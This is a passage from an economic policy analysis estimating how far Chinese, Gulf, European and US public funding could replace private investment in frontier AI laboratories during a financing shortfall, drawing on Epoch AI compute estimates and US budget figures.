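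Other leading developers also relied on a mixture of sources. The national AI fund invested in Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, in a round that valued it at $35 billion. A vehicle of China's social security fund became a shareholder in July 2026, ifeng (凤凰网) reported. Zhipu took money from several cities' investment companies in 2025 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax listed there the same month, raising $619 million, and its share price doubled on the first day, according to the USCC. Both companies' shares later fell sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell. Alibaba and Tencent, like the American hyperscalers, can pay for models largely from the profits of older businesses.

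The state supplies perhaps nine-tenths of the money in Chinese venture and private equity funds, but it provided about 19 percent of DeepSeek's two funding rounds. Private investors left companies they thought would struggle to list or make a profit, but they were still competing to invest in the best-known AI laboratory. The Chinese state has therefore not yet had to replace private capital in frontier AI.

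### Chinese spending as a reason for American spending

Supporters of public funding for American technology often point to Chinese subsidies, as the Pentagon's lending office did in its budget request. The known investments in Chinese AI labs give this argument limited support. State investors put about $4.4 billion into DeepSeek over two funding rounds, an amount that four American hyperscalers together expected to spend in just over two days.

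The broader figures are less certain but also show a large gap between American and Chinese spending. The USCC cites estimates that the four US hyperscalers' AI capital expenditure was at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. A Bank of America forecast put all of China's AI capital expenditure at up to $98 billion, more than half of it government-led. Some of that money was probably wasted. Three inland provinces offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half, yet data centres there were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity.

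Chip manufacturing is different because the Chinese state has spent heavily on it for over a decade, on a scale private investors would not have matched. That is a reasonable argument for subsidising American chip factories, which Congress already does, but not for funding OpenAI's next training run.

A more serious argument is that if private investors in China and the United States lost confidence at once, DeepSeek might keep training new models while its American rivals cut back. Chinese state companies put tens of billions of yuan into DeepSeek within a few months, and no legislature had to vote on it. The argument is untested, because private investors were still eager in 2026. In the last downturn, state funds cut their commitments and demanded money back from failing start-ups, and they might do so again. But rescuing two or three famous laboratories would cost Beijing far less than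 supporting thousands of start-ups, and officials who fear blame for a bad investment would probably feel safer if the leadership had ordered it.

The United States is also partly responsible for the Chinese state's larger role in funding AI. Its export controls helped push up the price of the chips that DeepSeek needed so much money to buy, and since January 2025 it has restricted American investment in Chinese AI. If a Chinese telecom company replaces foreign investors who left for such reasons, that is weak evidence of a state drive towards AGI, and specialists dispute whether such a drive exists.

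### The Gulf

The Gulf states have more money available for American frontier laboratories than any Chinese fund does. Their sovereign wealth funds hold roughly $5 trillion, mostly from oil and gas. MGX, the Abu Dhabi company that helped found Stargate, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and Humain, a Saudi state company, invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. MGX also joined BlackRock, Nvidia and others in a $40 billion deal for Aligned Data Centers, though the money spent buying an existing company goes mostly to its previous owners.

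Announced sums are far larger. In March 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia has promised at least $600 billion. Both totals are statements of intent and cover many industries besides AI, so they are a poor guide to how much money an AI laboratory could get.

Gulf governments want returns, an economy that depends less on oil, and American chips. The Emirates pursued the last two in a May 2025 deal, in which Washington supported a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and the Emirates agreed to finance American data centres at least as large as their own. Washington set conditions on the deal to protect American national security, but that is not why the Gulf investors are paying.

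Gulf money matters at the frontier of AI. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He disliked the idea of enriching authoritarian rulers but decided to seek the investment.

A Gulf fund can decide quickly and needs no appropriation, so it could plausibly replace private investors in one laboratory for a year or two. But so far these funds have mostly joined funding rounds that private investors also wanted. They own many shares that would lose value in an AI crash, and low oil prices could leave them short of cash at the same time. Washington might also refuse to let a foreign government take control of a struggling laboratory, much as a security review once drove a Hong Kong buyer away from Global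 Crossing. That would remove one possible rescuer and put more pressure on the American government to fund the laboratory itself.

### Europe

In Paris in February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that, and only €50 billion was to come through the EU. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if fully raised, the fund would equal less than two weeks of spending by four American hyperscalers.

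The Commission's main stated reason for the gigafactories is that it wants European companies and researchers to be able to train large models without relying on American clouds. Von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries run together. She did not propose to keep a particular company at the frontier.

Commitments came slowly. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest for gigafactory sites in 16 countries. EU governments adopted the funding rules only in January 2026, before anyone had chosen a site. The EU and the host countries together are supposed to cover about a third of the capital cost, and private partners the rest.

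Europe's plan would therefore shrink if private investors withdrew, just as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation ran out of projects when its partners left. Governments could raise their share, but then the same €20 billion would pay for fewer sites. A finished gigafactory would make it easier for Mistral, the leading French developer, to rent chips, but Mistral would still need investors to fund its staff and the rent. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, invested much less.

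## How much of a shortfall public money could cover

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by Epoch AI, estimates how much computing the United States could buy if it spent a similar share of GDP on AI as it once did on the atomic bomb or the moon landings. It assumes that the government starts the project and pools private companies' computers. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's spending at the height of the Apollo programme was about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion.

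### What an Apollo-sized project would buy

Berg and Ho measured computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and calculated how much computing the project could do in a 100-day training run. They assumed that it would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going to things other than hardware, and that the computing power a dollar buys would grow by 30 percent a year. This gave about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations (single steps of arithmetic). They also extrapolated Nvidia's American sales, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

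The project's chips would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts. Developers already planned to install more gas-fired capacity than that in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. But the estimate looks low. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that ratio, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need about 30 gigawatts, so the project's chips would have to be about four times as efficient as OpenAI's to need only 7.4.

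Berg and Ho's main assumption was that the project would have ample money and political support. They asked what physical limits it would meet, and did not predict that any government would pay for it. They also set aside the possibility that such a large buyer would drive up chip prices. They acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and that developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one.

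The project would not have added much to private spending, because $244 billion a year was close to what Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend on Nvidia's hardware anyway. Much of the gain would have come from putting the computers under one organisation, which Berg and Ho thought would by itself bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year.

Private spending has since overtaken these historical shares of GDP. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would total $732 billion, about what four hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026 alone. Klein's *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (2026) put the capital spending of five cloud companies in the first quarter at about 2 percent of American output, though some of that money went abroad or had nothing to do with AI. Juniewicz's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) counted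 only AI-related investment inside the United States and found that it was about 0.8 percent of GDP in the same quarter, which already equals Apollo's share. According to Fitzgerald, the four largest spenders then increased their spending by 22 percent between the second and third quarters.

### A gap of $210 billion

If companies plan to spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure in a year and private sources cover only 70 percent of it, the financing gap is $210 billion, or about 0.7 percent of US GDP. A government that filled the gap would spend nearly as large a share of the economy as the Apollo program did, just to keep construction on schedule.

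Current federal AI spending is far smaller. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts by 2026, up from $355 million in 2024. These contracts could be worth $91.8 billion if agencies bought everything the terms allow. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* attributes nearly 99 percent of that potential value to the Pentagon. For research, the most recent government-wide figure in Petersen's *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a request for $3.1 billion in fiscal year 2024.

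| Public money | Amount | Time span | Share of a $210 billion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission commitments | More than $5 billion | Several years for some agencies; no overall period published | 2 percent |
| Pentagon loans, at an expected loss of 10 percent | About $17 billion | One total, from money voted for 2025 and 2026 | 8 percent |
| Federal AI contracts, money committed | $7.2 billion | As counted in 2026 | 3 percent |
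| Federal AI research | $3.1 billion | Requested for fiscal 2024 | 1 percent |

These sums come to about $32 billion, or 15 percent of one year's gap. Even that is too high, because the categories overlap, much of the Genesis money is existing research spending under a new name, and the Pentagon has already committed some of its lending capacity. The $91.8 billion of potential contracts would help agencies place large orders quickly, without negotiating new agreements, but they could order only as much as Congress had funded.

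Congress could cover the gap with much less than $210 billion by using loans, because it would have to provide only the expected loss. At a loss of 10 percent, $210 billion of loans would need $21 billion. The Pentagon's lending office has asked for $20 billion, which would bring its total lending capacity to about $217 billion at that loss rate. That would be just enough for one year of the gap, if the office lent to nobody else and its lawyers accepted data centres as a critical technology. After a loss of confidence in AI, the expected loss might be 40 percent. The same money would then support only about $54 billion of loans, and covering the whole gap would take $84 billion from Congress.

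The gap also grows as companies plan to spend more. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending at $777 billion in 2026 and forecasts about $1.1 trillion in 2027. If 30 percent of the 2027 money were missing, the gap would be $330 billion, or about 1 percent of GDP.

But a gap of this kind would not necessarily shrink the industry. If companies could finance only 70 percent of the 2027 plan, they would still spend $770 billion, almost as much as in 2026. A 30 percent cut to the 2026 figure would leave $544 billion, well above the $416 billion spent in 2025. An official who wanted AI to keep advancing could reasonably let companies postpone some construction instead of funding the whole gap. Existing contracts make postponement harder, though. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald.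 Buyers can renegotiate some contracts, but their suppliers then lose income they have often borrowed against.

### Keeping only the frontier laboratories going

A government could pay only for frontier development and let the rest of the buildout shrink. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20 to 30 percent of AI computing power in 2025, and the same share of $700 billion is $140 billion to $210 billion a year. At the upper end, this would cost the state at least as much as filling the whole gap in the first example.

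This estimate is probably too high because laboratories mostly rent their computers, paying over several years to use data centres that the hyperscalers pay for now. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's computing bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. If the bill had then stayed at $6 billion a quarter, Anthropic would have spent $21 billion over the year.

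Together that makes $71 billion, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. The total excludes xAI, which had less than half of OpenAI's computing power and has since rented one of its main data centres to Anthropic. Part of the $71 billion pays for running finished models for customers. If half of it went on research and training, the state could keep that work going for about $36 billion a year, roughly twice what the Pentagon's office could lend in total.

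Customers would also keep paying in some kinds of crisis. OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was about the same as its expected computing bill for 2026, and Anthropic's in May was nearly twice its annualised computing bill. Both companies have other large costs, including staff, so they could not spend all their revenue on computing. Still, if credit tightened but customers stayed, they might need public money mainly for expansion. If customers left as well, the state would have to cover much more of the $71 billion.

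These sums would buy only as much computing as the laboratories had in 2026, and staying at the frontier has required far more each year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI chips have given roughly 30 percent more computing for the same money each year. To keep quadrupling its computing power, a laboratory therefore has to roughly triple its spending every year. The $71 billion would become about $220 billion after one year, more than the entire gap in the first example, and about $670 billion after two.

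A state might not have to keep up that pace. In a general bust every developer would slow down, so an American laboratory with a flat budget could keep its lead over American rivals. Epoch AI points out that flat spending still adds chips for years, that the chips keep improving, and that researchers can train new models with a fixed amount of computing. But the security argument depends on the lead over China. If Chinese developers kept expanding while Washington held its funding flat, officials who had approved $71 billion to preserve that lead would soon be asked for more.

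A government that only wanted to keep using existing capabilities would need much less money. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $80 million in a year. But part of that decline comes from new models and better chips, so costs would probably fall more slowly if frontier research stopped.

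### Pooling computers and buying them cheaply

Berg and Ho calculated that pooling American computing resources would give the largest project four to five times as much computing, even without new power stations. Epoch AI's later figures suggest a smaller gain if only the laboratories took part. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million, so pooling them would roughly double what OpenAI had. Adding the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta would bring the total to about six million, or three and a half times what OpenAI had.

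Pooling the companies' existing computers for a single huge training run would require few new chips, but Google and Meta would have little reason to hand over their machines while their older businesses still made money. The government could perhaps use priority orders to get computing time from them first, but it would have to pay the normal price. Computers used for the training run also could not serve customers, and the state might have to replace the lost revenue. The machines are also hard to combine. Anthropic alone uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, spread over many sites.

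Buying data centres after a crash could save more. At Epoch AI's projected cost of $27 billion a gigawatt, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $51 billion to build new. If bankruptcies pushed the price down to a quarter of that, the government could buy equivalent data centres for about $13 billion. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run them at full power would cost about $1 billion a year. Staff and repairs would add to that, but the annual bill would still be small compared with the cost of rebuilding. Iridium's new owners and the Pentagon kept a $5 billion satellite network going cheaply in the same way.

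Prices would fall that far only if other buyers had disappeared. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one xAI data centre and part of another, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year. In a credit squeeze, a company with cash would probably outbid the government, as Microsoft's move into Abilene suggests. Prices would be lowest after people lost confidence in AI, when the security case for buying would also be weakest.

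The machines would not stay at the frontier for long either. Alphabet expects its servers to be useful for about six years, but when leading developers quadruple their computing power every year, a laboratory that adds none falls to a quarter of its rivals' level after one year. Buying the machines cheaply would save the state money on one generation of hardware, but it would still have to pay full price for the next.

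### How quickly Washington could pay

Worldwide AI debt issuance fell by four-fifths between June and September 2026. Congress usually takes much longer than that to approve spending. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress had not finished the 12 annual spending bills two months into fiscal year 2027, and that senators expected to replace the expiring stopgap law with another lasting until February or March. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the military spent all of fiscal year 2025 under such a law, for the first time in its history.

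Congress can attach new spending to a stopgap funding bill. In November the White House submitted a list of requested additions that included more defence money, a missile defence system and wildfire suppression. The items Trapnell names do not include help for AI companies, but Congress could fund an AI laboratory the same way, and the money could arrive within weeks if both parties agreed.

The president could take some measures sooner, without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon's office could use its remaining lending capacity, perhaps $12 billion at a 10 percent expected loss. Agencies could buy more AI services with money they already have, and the Energy Department could offer time on its supercomputers. The Treasury could try to use the Exchange Stabilization Fund, although lending from a currency fund to an AI company would invite a lawsuit. These measures might keep one laboratory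 going for some months while Congress debated, but they could not replace $210 billion.

Agencies may also have less money to redirect than their budgets suggest. In *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) describes how the war with Iran drained the operations and maintenance accounts that the Pentagon uses to buy most of its AI software for commanders. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to adopt AI faster and, in a separate memorandum, told the whole national-security establishment to do the same. That month the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, but the request set aside no money for the software those orders called for, and the closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy".

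Lackey's company sells such software to the Pentagon, and he acknowledges that emergency requests rarely have such narrow labels. Still, the episode is a reason not to assume that a security directive will come with funding. The administration had called AI vital to the military but did not specifically request money even to use it, which costs much less than developing it.

The Pentagon's loan office faces a similar problem. Its $20 billion request depends on reconciliation, through which the administration had hoped to raise about $350 billion for defence. Lackey reports that leading Republican appropriators were already discouraging the idea by the summer, months before their party lost both chambers.

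### The deficit

The United States could borrow $210 billion to cover the shortfall. That would add less than 3 percent to federal spending, which was $7.4 trillion in fiscal 2026, against revenue of $5.4 trillion (Ma 2026, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*). It is also only about half of the $409 billion deficit the government ran in October 2026 alone (Rainey 2026, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*).

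But these figures also show why Congress might refuse. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) described the annual deficit as the largest in five years and put the national debt above $40 trillion. The part held by the public now exceeds the country's annual output, and the government spends more on interest than on defence. At an interest rate of 5 percent, borrowing $210 billion would add $10.5 billion a year in interest. An AI crash would probably also reduce tax revenue by lowering profits and capital gains, so Congress would be considering the request when the deficit was already growing.

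Defence hawks could object as well. The Senate's draft defence spending bill for 2027 comes to $1.07 trillion, and $210 billion is about a fifth of that. The committee that wrote the bill thinks the armed forces still have too few munitions. Its members would have to decide whether funding OpenAI's data centres would do more for national security than buying missiles.

### The precedent of 2020

Only 2020 and 2021 had larger deficits than 2026 (Harring, 2026, *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*). Those years are the best evidence that Congress can approve very large sums quickly. On 27 March 2020, sixteen days after the World Health Organization declared Covid a pandemic, Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, which the Senate had passed by 96 votes to none. A payment of $210 billion to keep AI development going would be less than a tenth as large,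 before adjusting for inflation.

Covid relief was much easier to pass and finance than aid to AI companies would be. The money went to households, hospitals and businesses in every district, and few voters blamed them for the pandemic. The government could also borrow for ten years at less than 1 percent. AI companies would be asking for help after a bust that many people would blame on them, and the new majority in Congress includes members who campaigned against a bailout. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions for AGI partly because of its response to Covid, but a faster vote requires members to agree on who deserves the money.

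In the same law, Congress set aside $17 billion for loans to businesses critical to national security, a small programme much closer to an AI rescue. Many people in Washington expected Boeing to take most of the money, but Boeing instead raised $25 billion from bond investors at the end of April. The Treasury lent less than $1 billion, nearly all of it to one trucking company that carried freight for the Pentagon, and took about 30 percent of that company's shares.

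Private lenders had returned partly because the Federal Reserve promised in March to buy corporate bonds. It bought only about $14 billion of them, including shares in bond funds, yet companies were soon borrowing record amounts. In a credit squeeze, a convincing government promise to buy bonds could therefore close a funding gap many times larger than the amount the government spends. But the Fed's programme mainly covered companies with good credit ratings. A similar one might help Microsoft or Alphabet keep building, but an AI lab or neocloud with weak credit would still have to find its own lender.
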